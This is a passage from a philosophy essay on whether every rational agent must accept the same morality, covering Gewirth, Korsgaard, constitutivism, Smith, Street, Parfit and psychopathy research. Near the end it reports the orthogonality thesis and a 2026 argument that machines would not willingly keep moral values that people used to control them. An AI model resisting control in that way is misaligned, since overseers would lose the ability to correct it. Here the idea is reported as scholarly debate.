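- If someone is an agent from one point of view, he or she is an agent from every point of view.

The first three steps argue from what I need to what I have a right to. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so I ought to have them. If I ought to have them, it ought to be possible for me to have them. If that ought to be possible, nobody ought to interfere with them, which is what it means to have a right to them.

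The premise about what is necessarily good does most of this work. In symbols it is roughly

◇φ → O(φ | □Good(a, φ)),

where φ is a state of affairs, a is an agent, ◇ means "possibly", and O(φ | ψ) means that φ ought to be so given ψ. The box stands for a special kind of necessity, which covers only what is true in every context in which someone might say it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the premise as the intuitive idea of seeking the good, and call it the weakest one they could find that makes the proof work.

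But seeking one's own good is something an agent does, and the formula doesn't mention anyone doing anything. The notes to the proof gloss the result as "I ought to pursue my FWB", where FWB is freedom and well-being. The formula means that it ought to be the case that I have freedom and well-being, whoever has to bring this about. If it meant only that the collector ought to look after himself, nothing would follow about what other people ought to do.

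The premise also looks less plausible given how little "good" means here. Gewirth sometimes treats "this is good for me" as meaning that I am motivated to achieve it. On that reading, the premise is that whatever an agent cannot help being motivated to achieve ought to be so, as long as it is possible. I see no reason for the collector to believe this about anyone else's motives.

The premise covers everyone's good, because the letter a stands for any agent. If he accepts it, he has already accepted that whatever is necessarily good for the prisoner ought to be so. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that the final generalisation from "I" to everybody is purely logical and uses no universal moral principle. The step is logical, but it follows so easily because one premise is already about what ought to be so for the sake of every agent.

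The premise about interference is also odd. If a drought makes it impossible for a farmer to stay healthy, the premise implies that somebody is interfering with his health. A better definition might fix this, but the example shows that a premise can pass the computer's tests and still be false.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which summarises the project, says that the programs found only minor problems in Gewirth's argument. They may be minor for a logician, who can repair each one with a line of symbols, but one of those lines contains the step that Williams refused to take. The formalisation is valuable because it shows exactly what a defender of Gewirth has to persuade people to accept.

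Fuenmayor and Benzmüller became interested in Gewirth's principle partly because András Kornai had proposed it as a safeguard for artificial general intelligence. On his proposal, a machine that recognised itself and human beings as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. If Williams is right, the machine could refuse to respect them without contradiction, as the collector can.

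### From reflection to humanity

Korsgaard's argument relies less on what agents need and more on how they make decisions. It goes roughly like this:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it.
2. To answer, they need a reason, and what they count as a reason depends on how they think of themselves.
3. They could give up any particular way of thinking of themselves, but without any at all they would have no reason to do anything.
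4. They need one because they are reflective beings, so anyone who acts for reasons must value his or her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, so anyone who values his or her own humanity must value everyone's.

Korsgaard calls the self-conceptions in step 2 practical identities. A nurse might stay after her shift because she couldn't respect herself as a nurse if she left a patient in distress. Being a judge or a friend can give someone reasons in the same way. The collector has a practical identity too, and he would never sell his albums to pay for a holiday. Korsgaard uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to reflect and act for reasons, so a Martian with that capacity would have it.

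The step to valuing one's own humanity is doubtful, because people don't always value whatever makes them need something. An addict values money because his addiction makes him need it, but he may hate his addiction. Korsgaard could reply that an addict can reflect on his addiction and reject it, whereas nobody can consider rejecting reflection without reflecting. Even so, the collector might value his capacity for reflection as a tool for choosing stamps, and that reason gives the prisoner's capacity no importance.

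Even if he does value his own humanity for its own sake, the argument must still show that he has to value everyone's. G. A. Cohen tested this step in a commentary in the same book. He imagined an idealised Mafioso who cares nothing about relieving suffering or keeping promises as such, but lives by a code of strength and honour. When the Mafioso has to do something hideous and is tempted to run away, he reminds himself who he is and steels himself to do it.

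The Mafioso seems to do everything Korsgaard describes. He steps back from a desire, consults his conception of himself and concludes that he must carry out the killing. If obligations come from practical identities, his obligation to kill is as genuine as the nurse's obligation to stay with her patient. Cohen thought Korsgaard had explained what it is like to be under an obligation without showing that its content must be moral.

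Korsgaard agreed that the Mafioso's obligation is real in a sense, because he has endorsed his code. But she thought he had stopped reflecting too soon. If he asked why being strong matters, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. If her other arguments are sound, he would then find that everybody's humanity matters, and he would have to stop being a Mafioso.

Her reply therefore depends on the claim that reasons are public. She supports this partly with an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a language only one person could ever understand is impossible, because nothing would distinguish using its words correctly from merely seeming to. Korsgaard thinks that essentially private reasons are impossible too. But the Mafioso's reasons aren't private in the way such a language would be, since his victims understand why he wants their money. A chess player also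 understands why her opponent wants her queen, but this gives her no reason to let him take it.

Korsgaard also appeals to how we respond when people speak to us. If someone calls your name in the street, you can't hear it as mere noise, and you now need a reason to keep walking. Similarly, suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. Korsgaard thinks you would have to admit that you would resent it. You would think that your tormentor had a reason to stop, and that this reason came from the fact that you are a person, and the stranger is one too.

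This describes most people well, and it might shame the bored prison guard. But the collector can understand a plea without counting it as a reason, just as he can understand an auctioneer's plea for one more bid and still not bid. If someone tortured him, he would do anything to make it stop, but he wouldn't have to resent it or think that his torturer was wronging him. Korsgaard's argument requires him to go from wanting others not to hurt him to thinking that they ought not to, and Gewirth's argument failed at the same step.

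Some critics share her hope of grounding morality in reason. Turan (2022), in *Kantian Constitutivism as an Alternative to Moral Realism*, argues that she reduces the force of morality to that of consistency, and that unless she tacitly assumes humanity has a value independent of what anyone thinks, her argument can support only principles that each person must hold from their own standpoint. Turan would treat the moral law as a law of how pure reason works, much as the laws of logic govern thinking about facts, but admits that this is a substantial claim. The collector is as much of a problem for this view as for Kant's.

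### The rules of the game

Korsgaard's view is a form of constitutivism, which holds that some requirements bind every agent because following them is part of what acting is. David Enoch's *Shmagency revisited* (2011) describes constitutivism as a family of views that try to ground all requirements and reasons in the norms, standards, motives or aims that make something an agent.

Ferrero, in *Constitutivism, Moral*, says that constitutivists hope to explain the authority of morality without appealing to moral facts that hold independently of our nature as agents. The usual model for this explanation is chess. If you move your bishop straight up the board, you have stopped playing chess, and anyone who asks why bishops have to move diagonally has misunderstood the game. We don't need to find a special fact in the universe to explain why the rule binds chess players.

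But a standard that comes with a thing doesn't always give us a reason to meet it. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points out that we may have conclusive reason to destroy a knife that is perfect by the standards for knives, because someone is using it as a weapon. Similarly, the rules of chess have authority only over people who have some reason to play. Ferrero says that constitutivists therefore have to show both that the norms of morality and rationality follow from the nature of agency and that we cannot help being agents.

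Constitutivists also have trouble explaining wrongdoing. If being moral is part of acting, as moving bishops diagonally is part of playing chess, then a murderer apparently hasn't acted, and it is hard to see how we could blame him for what he did. Constitutivists can reply that being moral is more like trying to win than like obeying the rules. A player who overlooks a checkmate is still playing chess, and we can criticise her move by an aim she already has. Likewise, a murderer would still be acting, but badly by the standard of action itself. This is a reasonable answer, but constitutivists have to say what the aim of action is, and why the collector fails to achieve it when he gets his stamp.

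### Why not be a shmagent?

Suppose constitutivists succeed in showing that some aim is part of being an agent. In Korsgaard's later work, this aim is to constitute oneself, or roughly, to make oneself into a unified person through one's choices. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim. The shmagent replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." If only beings with that aim can act, it is perfectly happy to perform "shmactions" instead.

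Someone could say much the same about chess. If I push the pieces around to make a pretty pattern, you can tell me I'm not playing chess, and I can agree and carry on. To change my mind, you would have to give me a reason to play, and the rules of chess don't contain one. Enoch concludes that constitutivists need an independent reason to be an agent, which the nature of agency can't supply.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess because we can't get out of it. First, all other activities fall under agency, so anyone who plays chess, gives it up or takes up knitting is acting. Second, a chess player can put the game aside while she decides whether to go on with it, but we can't step outside agency to decide whether it is worthwhile, because weighing reasons is something agents do. (He credits J. David Velleman, another leading constitutivist, with some of the clearest statements of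 this second point.)

Ferrero allows that people can stop being agents by falling asleep, losing consciousness or dying, and that some choose to die. But a man deciding whether to kill himself is looking for a good enough reason, and if he decides to go ahead, he has to remain an agent long enough to carry out his plan. A being truly indifferent to reasons couldn't challenge constitutivism. Even if it happened to produce the shmagent's speech, it wouldn't be making an objection, so we would have no reason to answer it.

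Enoch anticipated a reply of this kind. The shmagent says that even if he can't leave the game of agency, he can play it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest", without accepting its aims as his own. People can play chess this way. Someone forced to play at gunpoint may make excellent moves without caring about winning, and he will cheat or stop as soon as he safely can.

According to Ferrero, such a man is only pretending to play chess, and nobody can merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is something agents do. He seems right about that, but Enoch's point doesn't depend on pretence. Someone may be unable to stop caring what the neighbours think and still see no reason to care. Ferrero says that an urge a person feels detached from can't be what makes him an agent. That may be true, but growing old is unavoidable too, and that gives nobody a reason to pursue it. Constitutivists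 still have to explain why we have a reason to pursue an aim just because we can't lack it.

### Disarming the sceptic

Enoch also objects that, even if Ferrero is right, constitutivists have shown only that nobody can coherently take up the shmagent's position in an argument, not that the position is wrong. He thinks a sceptical challenge doesn't need an actual sceptic to put it forward, because it can reveal a conflict among our own beliefs. We can't resolve that conflict by proving that nobody could sincerely defend the troubling conclusion. *Shmagency Revisited* develops this comparison with scepticism about knowledge and considers how far the challenge depends on the details of each constitutivist's view.

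Ferrero agrees that his argument disarms this kind of sceptic without refuting him. He relates this limitation to Barry Stroud's well-known 1968 objection to arguments that infer how the world is from what we have to believe in order to think at all. Stroud said that such arguments may show that we can't give up a belief, but the belief could still be false. Ferrero thinks it would still be quite an achievement to show that no rational being could be persuaded by scepticism while reasoning correctly.

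It would be, and it would give people who want a universally compelling argument much of what they want. Gewirth's argument has the same limitation by design, because it aims to show only that every agent must accept that all agents have rights. Agents might have to accept this even if it weren't true, so the argument wouldn't settle whether torturing the prisoner really is wrong.

Some defenders of constitutivism do not rely on inescapability. Matthew Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from, and that Enoch's objection therefore seems much stronger than it is. One could develop this thought by holding that a reason for action is simply whatever bears on the aim of agency. Asking for a further reason to have that aim would then be confused, because any such reason would already depend on the aim.

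*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons with real authority even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Motherhood looks like a similar case, since a woman may have had no good reason to become a mother and still have a strong reason to feed her child. But her reason seems to be that the child is hungry, not that she would otherwise fail to count as a mother.

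### How much is part of agency?

The collector is a problem for constitutivists even if they can answer Enoch. Ferrero describes agency as the capacity to guide one's conduct by reasons, and to ask for and give them. The collector has this capacity. He can explain why he bid for one stamp and not another, and he'll listen to anyone who tells him that he paid too much. He can't escape agency in this sense, but it doesn't require him to spare the prisoner. Ferrero doesn't try to derive particular moral norms from agency, and he notes that critics such as Kieran Setiya think it is too thin to yield substantive norms.

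Constitutivists can add requirements to agency, for example by saying that nobody really acts without valuing everyone's humanity. All agents will then be committed to morality, but the collector will be a shmagent rather than an agent, and refusing to call what he does "action" won't stop him from taking the stamp. Ferrero doubts that we have any right to imagine shmagents as so similar to agents. But if agency requires concern for humanity, the collector is a shmagent who reasons, plans and argues as we do, and differs from us in what he cares about.

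The more moral content constitutivists build into agency, the easier agency is to escape. Ferrero recognises that Enoch's idea could cause trouble for particular accounts of agency, even if it fails against constitutivism in general. Accounts meant to yield morality seem the most vulnerable to it.

A constitutivist might look for an aim that anyone who thinks and acts must have, but that still favours some ways of living over others. Velleman believes he has found one, though it doesn't lead him to absolutism.

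### Variations on a theme

Velleman thinks that agents need to make sense of one another and to one another, and that this need is part of what makes them agents. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (2015), he compares people to the users of an online world, who act through figures on a screen. Users give their figures a character that other users can interpret, and he thinks we do something similar with our own bodies. People in a shop know how to deal with a woman who picks up a loaf and joins the queue, but not with one who picks up a loaf and starts bowing to it, unless bowing to bread is a custom there.

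People who live near one another have to deal with one another often, so they develop a shared stock of actions and of reasons for doing them. Different communities develop different stocks. Velleman concludes that there are many moralities, each valid only locally, and no universally valid one. He thinks moralities differ from mere customs, such as rules about which fork to use, because they make demands that people can't dismiss, on matters they can't avoid.

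One of his examples comes from the ethnography of the Sherpas of Nepal. A man accused another Sherpa of murdering his elder brother. The court flogged the accused, apparently crippling him for life, and later flogged both men at the same time, but neither would change his story. On the prime minister's advice, the court then settled the matter with dice. The accused won two throws out of three, and the court declared him innocent. The accuser had to give him a token gift.

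The ethnographers Velleman quotes say that the court used the floggings to push the two men into agreeing on a story, not to find out what had happened. Sherpas had to go on living beside their opponents, so they preferred a story that let everyone save face. Velleman says that we would certainly condemn such a procedure in Europe, but hesitate to condemn it among people whose conception of themselves makes it intelligible. He thinks this hesitation is the root of relativism.

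To turn it into a theory, Velleman has to avoid Boghossian's dilemma, so "permissible for the Sherpas" must mean more than that Sherpas permit it or that their circumstances justify it. In *Morality Here and There*, a chapter that LibreTexts reproduces, he suggests that being permissible is like being to the north. A village can really be to the north of where you are standing, but nothing can be to the north except relative to some place.

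An absolutist believes that you and I are forbidden to lie because lying is wrong, whereas Velleman's relativist believes that lying is wrong because it is forbidden from your perspective and from mine. A perspective in this sense is more than a set of circumstances. According to Velleman, a relativist has to hold that a Nepalese herder and an American academic could face exactly the same facts and have reasons to do different things, because they draw guidance from the facts differently.

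Like Harman's version, this relativism does more than describe moral codes, but the Sherpa case supports it less than Velleman suggests. Many people would say without hesitation that it was wrong to cripple a man who might have been innocent, wherever it happened. An absolutist can also attribute some of our reluctance to condemn it to the circumstances, because a small community with no prisons has to handle its quarrels somehow.

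Velleman denies that communities with different moralities contradict each other. He thinks they often lack the common ground needed to disagree, because they recognise different actions and their reasons belong to different perspectives. That may be true of remote customs, but people almost everywhere understand what a flogging is. If the crippled man had told a foreign doctor that the court should have left him alone, the doctor would have known what he meant and could have agreed.

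Although Velleman is a relativist, he doesn't think that anything could be a morality. People are aware of themselves as persons whom others can see and interpret. He regards this awareness as essential to being a person, and thinks many of our ways of valuing people respond to it. He therefore expects human communities to develop reasons that we would recognise as moral. Moralities are like variations on some themes, except that there is no fact about which of them states the themes.

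Velleman's view fits actual moralities better than a derivation of one moral law would, because it predicts both their differences and their similarities. But it gives absolutists little to use against the collector. He makes perfect sense to himself when he takes the stamp. If his neighbours think torture is monstrous, he might find it awkward to explain where he got it, but he could lie to them or move. The employee of Murder, Incorporated doesn't have this problem, because everyone in the "family" understands him.

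In Velleman's view, the moralities of distant communities might never converge, even under ideal conditions. He calls it merely an optimistic thought that the world's moralities would be the same once each community had removed its inconsistencies and allowed for its circumstances.

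## Would fully rational agents end with the same values?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith was more confident of agreement than Velleman, and his claim was about individuals rather than communities. He argued that we could expect everyone who was fully informed and fully rational to want the same things, which philosophers call convergence. If he was right, the stamp collector cares only about stamps because he is not yet fully informed and rational, and he would refuse to torture the prisoner if he were.

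### A faultless adviser

Smith wanted to reconcile the common beliefs that moral questions have objective answers and that moral judgments motivate the people who make them. Hubin (1999), in *Converging on values*, explains that these beliefs are hard to combine if motivation comes from desires, since desires vary from person to person.

Smith's solution was that what you have reason to do is what a fully rational version of you would want you to do in your actual situation. Its advice to you can differ from what it would do itself. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) gives the example of a man who wants only pleasure and would get more of it in the long run from an apple than from a chocolate. His rational self would just eat the apple. But suppose the man can resist the chocolate only by doing something painful, such as pinching himself very hard. If the pain would outweigh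 the benefit of the apple, his rational self would advise him to eat the chocolate.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out what Smith meant by full rationality. A fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates correctly, which includes imagining the options properly and working out the means to their ends. Smith took these conditions from Bernard Williams and added that the agent must not be depressed or apathetic, and must want their desires to be coherent and justified. None of these conditions includes concern for other people, so if fully rational agents all came to have such concern, it would not be merely by definition.

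Smith gave two arguments for thinking that talk of reasons presupposes convergence. One is that people argue about reasons. If you say there is a reason to give to famine relief and your brother denies it, you seem to disagree. But if you were talking about what your rational self would want, and he about what his would want, you might both be right. The other is that without convergence, people's reasons would depend on whichever desires they happened to start with. Smith thought this would make reasons arbitrary and so take away their authority.

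This is why agreement among human beings would not have been enough for Smith. He asks us to imagine that everyone who exists wants just one thing, that the world should contain as much pleasure as possible. They agree only by luck, because there might have been different people who all wanted something else. He concludes that every possible being with fully rational desires would have to agree, including Martians and the collector.

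### Making desires fit together

Smith thought that rational people try to organise their desires into a system, as they do their beliefs. Suppose a woman wants to help her neighbour, her cousin and a man who has just fallen over outside her house. She may realise that a general desire to help people in trouble would make sense of all three. But strangers abroad are in trouble too, and she has never cared about them. She now has to extend her concern to them or find a relevant difference. Such reasoning can create desires, and it can also destroy them, as when someone finds that nothing else he cares about supports an old grudge.

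Smith's account relied on moral argument to lead ideal reasoners to the same desires. He held that it is incoherent to believe something desirable and not desire it, so people who change their minds about what is desirable should also change what they want. If ideal reasoners all reached the same beliefs about what is desirable, they would end with the same desires.

Smith was optimistic that fully rational agents would end with the same values. He argued that moral arguments tend to produce agreement, and Sobel quotes him as saying that the best explanation for this is "our convergence upon a set of extremely unobvious a priori moral truths". He added that people had resolved disputes through argument that once looked hopeless. He expected more agreement as religion declined and people became better at critical thinking.

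### Tastes and ideals

Sobel argues that Smith gave no good grounds for thinking that reasons require convergence, or for expecting it to happen. He starts with tastes. Some people prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, and usually nothing else they want puts any pressure on them to change. Sobel expects such differences to survive rational deliberation.

Smith had anticipated this. He preferred beer to wine, but he could treat his preference as part of his circumstances. He and a wine drinker could then agree that whoever prefers wine has a reason to go to a bar with good wine. They would want the same thing for anyone with a given taste, including themselves.

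Sobel admires this answer but points out that people don't treat everything they care about as a taste. He borrows an example from Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he ever came to like it. Gibbard also wanted not to be cruel, even if he came to want to be. Sobel calls preferences of this second kind ideals. To converge fully, Smith's rational agents would have to agree on which preferences are ideals and share the same ideals.

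Some ideals have nothing to do with morality. For example, a man may want to keep dressing elegantly even if he stops caring about clothes, without thinking that scruffy people are irrational or wrong. If Smith is right, the man would either lose this ideal once he was fully rational or see that reason requires everyone to be elegant.

The demand for coherence does little to change the collector. The woman who wanted to help her neighbour could extend her concern to strangers because she already had some concern for people in trouble. The collector, who wants rare stamps from Mauritius and British Guiana, may likewise conclude that he should want rare stamps from everywhere. People with many desires often find that some conflict, but the collector wants only stamps, so his desires are already very unified.

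Smith now accepts that people can want very different things even if their desires are general, coherent and unified. Hills (2008) goes further in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, arguing that rational deliberation doesn't require people to make their desires systematic.

### Do reasons need agreement?

Sobel also rejects both of Smith's arguments that reasons require convergence. Suppose two friends disagree about whether Anna has a reason to change jobs. They can both be talking about what Anna would want if she deliberated well, and one of them can be wrong, even if the friends would want different things for themselves.

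As for arbitrariness, liking chocolate ice cream seems a good reason to order it. Smith's view implies that if rational agents don't converge, nobody has a reason to do anything, even to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously. Smith could say instead that each reason requires agreement only about the thing it favours. But a person would still have no reason to choose a flavour he likes over one that disgusts him unless every rational agent would agree, as the beer and wine drinkers do, about what to want for someone with his tastes.

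Sobel is persuasive about reasons in general, but Smith's worry about arbitrariness is more serious when the reasons are moral. Many people would mind if their reasons not to torture depended on their tastes, though few mind that their reasons for choosing a dessert do. Sobel concedes that a view like his probably can't support moral reasons that apply to all rational agents as such. So if reasons depend on what people would want after ideal deliberation, Smith was probably right that absolutism in Harman's strong sense needs some convergence.

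The historical evidence for convergence is weak. Sobel points out that people have often reached moral agreement because of bad arguments, deference to religion or force. People who share words such as "cruel" and "generous" also agree about much before they argue. Smith needs cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because they knew the facts and heard good arguments. Sobel adds that Smith can't easily rely on agreements that religion produced, because Smith thinks religion held back moral reasoning.

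### Shinger and Shcanlon

Smith no longer thinks his book showed that rational agents would converge. He explains the problem by imagining two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, modelled on the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. Both end with coherent beliefs and desires, but only Shinger wants what a utilitarian would want.

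To decide whether either of them is an ideal reasoner, we need to know whose premises are credible. Smith had defined the desirable as whatever ideal reasoners would converge on wanting, so it would be circular for him to define credible premises as the ones that lead to knowledge of what is desirable. He now calls the book's attempt to vindicate morality "a failure", and says it is no surprise that some people take the book to support an error theory like Joyce's.

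In 1994 Smith tried to exclude some dissenters by accusing them of intellectual arrogance. One was Harman's successful criminal, who sees no reason not to harm people for profit. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's reply to this example is inadequate, and that the example is a problem for him because he requires full agreement. Smith now admits that he never managed to define arrogance without presupposing which desires ideal reasoners would share.

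But he hasn't given up on convergence. He now argues from the nature of agency, somewhat as constitutivists do, and *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) derives a pair of moral principles this way. In his 2024 paper, he compares theories of what people have reason to do and, other things being equal, prefers a theory on which ideal agents would do what they have reason to do more reliably. An ideal agent could be unreliable because the agent's desires change, so that what they do today ruins their later plans, or because other people get in their way.

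Smith thinks that ideal agents would be more reliable if they all wanted everyone to have the abilities needed to pursue their aims, and wanted not to interfere with anyone. He therefore counts these two desires as part of being an ideal agent, so all possible ideal agents share them, whatever else they want. He acknowledges that this convergence is more limited than he had hoped.

The collector can accept some of this. He needs his eyes and his albums, so he would like other people not to want to interfere with him. But it doesn't follow that being willing to interfere with the prisoner, who can't interfere with him, would make him a worse agent. Smith answers that an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents, and that anyone who lacks the two desires is open to criticism. The collector can reply that these desires make ideal agents more reliable as a group, and that he doesn't care how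 the group does. Smith says he has not yet shown that his account of ideal agents is the best one.

### The scratched finger and the coherent Caligula

David Hume would not have expected fully rational agents to end with the same values. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he said that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease. Hume thought that desires, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world as being a certain way, so they can't be false. He would call a desire unreasonable only if it depended on a mistake, as when someone wants to drink a glass of poison because he thinks it is water. A man who would let the world be destroyed to avoid a scratched finger isn't making this kind of mistake if he knows exactly what he is giving up.

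Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends a similar view by discussing what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One of them, an example she takes from Gibbard, is a Caligula who aims only to make other people suffer. Street thinks that what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, so a perfectly consistent Caligula would have every reason to carry on, while the rest of us would have excellent reasons to stop him. Many philosophers disagree and think that even this Caligula would have a reason to stop.

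Her case depends on imagining him in detail. The historical emperor is supposed to have loved his sister and spoiled his horse, and he must have wanted his guards not to murder him. His cruelty put many of his desires at risk, so he had reasons of his own to be kinder. To make Caligula consistent, we have to remove all of these desires except where they help him hurt people, which leaves someone more like an alien than a man. He can't want affection or feel shame. He can't even torture people for fun, because then he would have no reason to continue once he got bored.

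This helps explain why we find it hard to believe that Caligula has no reason to stop. When we imagine telling him to think about what he is doing, we probably imagine someone who would be troubled by it. But some people will picture the alien clearly and still say that he has a reason to stop, and Street can't prove them wrong by adding details. Her Caligula is a problem for Smith's original claim whether or not she is right about his reasons. If he could deliberate perfectly and still want only suffering, rational agents do not necessarily converge.

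### Pain on Tuesdays

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about what he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He doesn't think that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that someone else will feel it. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

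Derek Parfit concludes that the man is irrational although he makes no mistake about the facts. If pain will be just as bad on a Tuesday, the day of the week is no reason to care less about it. Parfit therefore rejects Hume's view that only mistakes can make a desire irrational. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared the man with people who put off an ordeal even though they know that the delay will make it worse. He thought that they have a reason not to put it off, because it will be worse. He also thought that its being further away is no reason to delay, because it will be no less painful when it comes and they will still be the ones who suffer it.

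In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit argued more generally that reasons depend on facts about what is valuable, not on what people would want after informed deliberation. Smith finds Parfit's arguments for this view inadequate in *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*.

Street thinks that the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays seems irrational only because we haven't imagined him properly. According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers two versions of him. In the first, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is calm about the next day's operation, but on Tuesday he is horrified and tries to escape it. His earlier self acts against his later one, so he isn't a good example of a consistent person.

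To make him consistent, Street adds that he is also indifferent to the pain while he is feeling it. She calls this version Indy. On Tuesdays Indy feels pain but isn't upset by it, rather like a Buddhist monk on hot coals. It now seems quite sensible for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

The post objects that Indy seems sensible only because he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon with no way to tell the date, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. So he may care about how the pain feels, while Parfit's man cares about the day itself. The post proposes a test in which Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine will cause the suffering, and if he chooses Tuesday, it will first convince him that it is Wednesday so that he doesn't become detached. If he chooses Wednesday,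 he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

Most people would probably think that Indy was mad if he chose Tuesday, but that doesn't show that he would be inconsistent. If he would be consistent, his desires give him no reason to choose Wednesday, and we have to decide whether a perfectly consistent person can be irrational. Parfit thinks one can. Street could say that we find the choice mad because no human being would make it.

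Even if Parfit is right, the example is not much help against the collector. The man's attitude to Tuesdays seems irrational partly because he cares about pain on every other day and makes one pointless exception. The collector has never cared about anyone else's pain, so he doesn't make an exception of the prisoner. An absolutist can say that it is just as arbitrary to distinguish your own pain from other people's as to distinguish Tuesday from Wednesday. But plenty of people who think the man is mad would find caring only about oneself intelligible, though wicked.

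### What can we learn from psychopaths?

Unlike the coherent Caligula, psychopaths are real. Psychologists use the term for people who feel little guilt or empathy, manipulate others and tend to act on impulse. Some seem to be amoralists, who understand moral claims but don't care about them.

Shaun Nichols, in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002), used psychopaths to challenge the view that morality comes from reason. He told students about a psychopath of normal intelligence who has killed people for their money, and who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Most of the students said this man did understand that hurting others is wrong. This suggests that people don't ordinarily think someone who understands morality must be moved by it.

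Nichols also argued that psychopaths' main problem is emotional. They can reason well enough to plan a fraud, but other people's distress doesn't affect them the way it affects the rest of us. If this explains why they treat people badly, reasoning alone probably isn't what stops everyone else from doing the same.

His evidence included experiments by the psychologist James Blair. Even young children usually say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. In 1995 Blair reported that psychopathic offenders were much worse than other offenders at drawing this distinction. Oddly, they tended to treat breaches of convention as moral wrongs, perhaps because they wanted to make a good impression.

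Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to prevent this in a study published in 2012. They told prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, so there was nothing to gain by calling everything wrong. Prisoners with high overall scores for psychopathy picked out the moral wrongs about as well as the others.

Defenders of moral rationalism, such as Heidi Maibom and Jeanette Kennett, reply that psychopaths reason badly too. They often abandon plans on a whim, and they are slow to learn from punishment. In an experiment that Joseph Newman and colleagues published in 1987, prisoners won or lost money by turning over cards from a pack, and their odds worsened as they played. Psychopaths played longer than other prisoners and lost more money. The difference disappeared when the experimenters displayed the results so far and made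 everyone wait five seconds before playing another card.

This makes psychopaths poor examples of Harman's clear-headed refusers, but it doesn't show that they don't care about others because they reason badly. A compulsive gambler also keeps playing when he should stop, yet he may love his children. Waiting five seconds improved psychopaths' card playing but probably didn't make them kinder.

In a 2018 meta-analysis of studies covering about 4,400 people, David Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld found that psychopathy had a correlation of about 0.16 with unusual answers to moral dilemmas and about 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. These effects are small. Squaring the correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers to the dilemmas and about 1 per cent of that in moral reasoning.

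The results count against the idea that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong, and they fit Nichols's students' view that someone can understand morality and not care about it. They are less of a problem for Smith, whose claim was about what people would want if they were fully rational, which very few psychopaths are. We would learn more from someone who had corrected every fault in his reasoning and still felt nothing for his victims, but no psychologist has found such a person.

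### The same dispute about artificial agents

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis applies the question to machines. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he claimed that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He argued that the thesis could be true even if there were moral facts that motivated every fully rational agent who grasped them, because a machine might be brilliant at planning but lack something else needed to grasp them. The thesis is therefore compatible with Smith's original claim, since a machine that cared only about stamps could be extremely intelligent in Bostrom's sense without being fully rational in Smith's.

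In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers explained how people's expectations about intelligent machines depend on their views about reason. Followers of Hume think a machine could become much more intelligent without acquiring better values. Followers of Kant may hope a much more rational machine would also be more moral. But if Bostrom is right that an agent can plan well without understanding morality, even a Kantian shouldn't assume that a clever machine will be good.

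Some replies from 2026 are about the machines people actually build. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the thesis does not apply to large language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge from what people have written. This may make some strange goals less likely, but it is possible to learn what people value without sharing their values, as a con man does. Heylighen also argues that any intelligence separated from values would face the frame problem, with far too many possibilities to consider and no way to tell which were relevant. But the collector can tell what is relevant by whether it has any bearing on stamps. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks machines might discover the same moral values we have, but would not willingly keep those values if we used them to control the machines.

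### Possible or likely?

Whether an agent is possible is a different question from whether it is likely, and the two questions matter to different people. Someone who builds intelligent machines or runs a prison mostly needs to know how likely a clever agent is to be cruel. Training or upbringing might make almost all agents kind, even if reason didn't require kindness.

Smith's original claim is false if a coherent agent could reason perfectly and still want only stamps, even if no such agent ever exists. Nobody has proved that such an agent is possible, since its desires might contain a contradiction that no one has noticed. But philosophers have long looked for such a contradiction, and Smith himself now thinks that making desires coherent and unified would not be enough to produce agreement.

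## Can someone have a reason that no argument could bring home to them?

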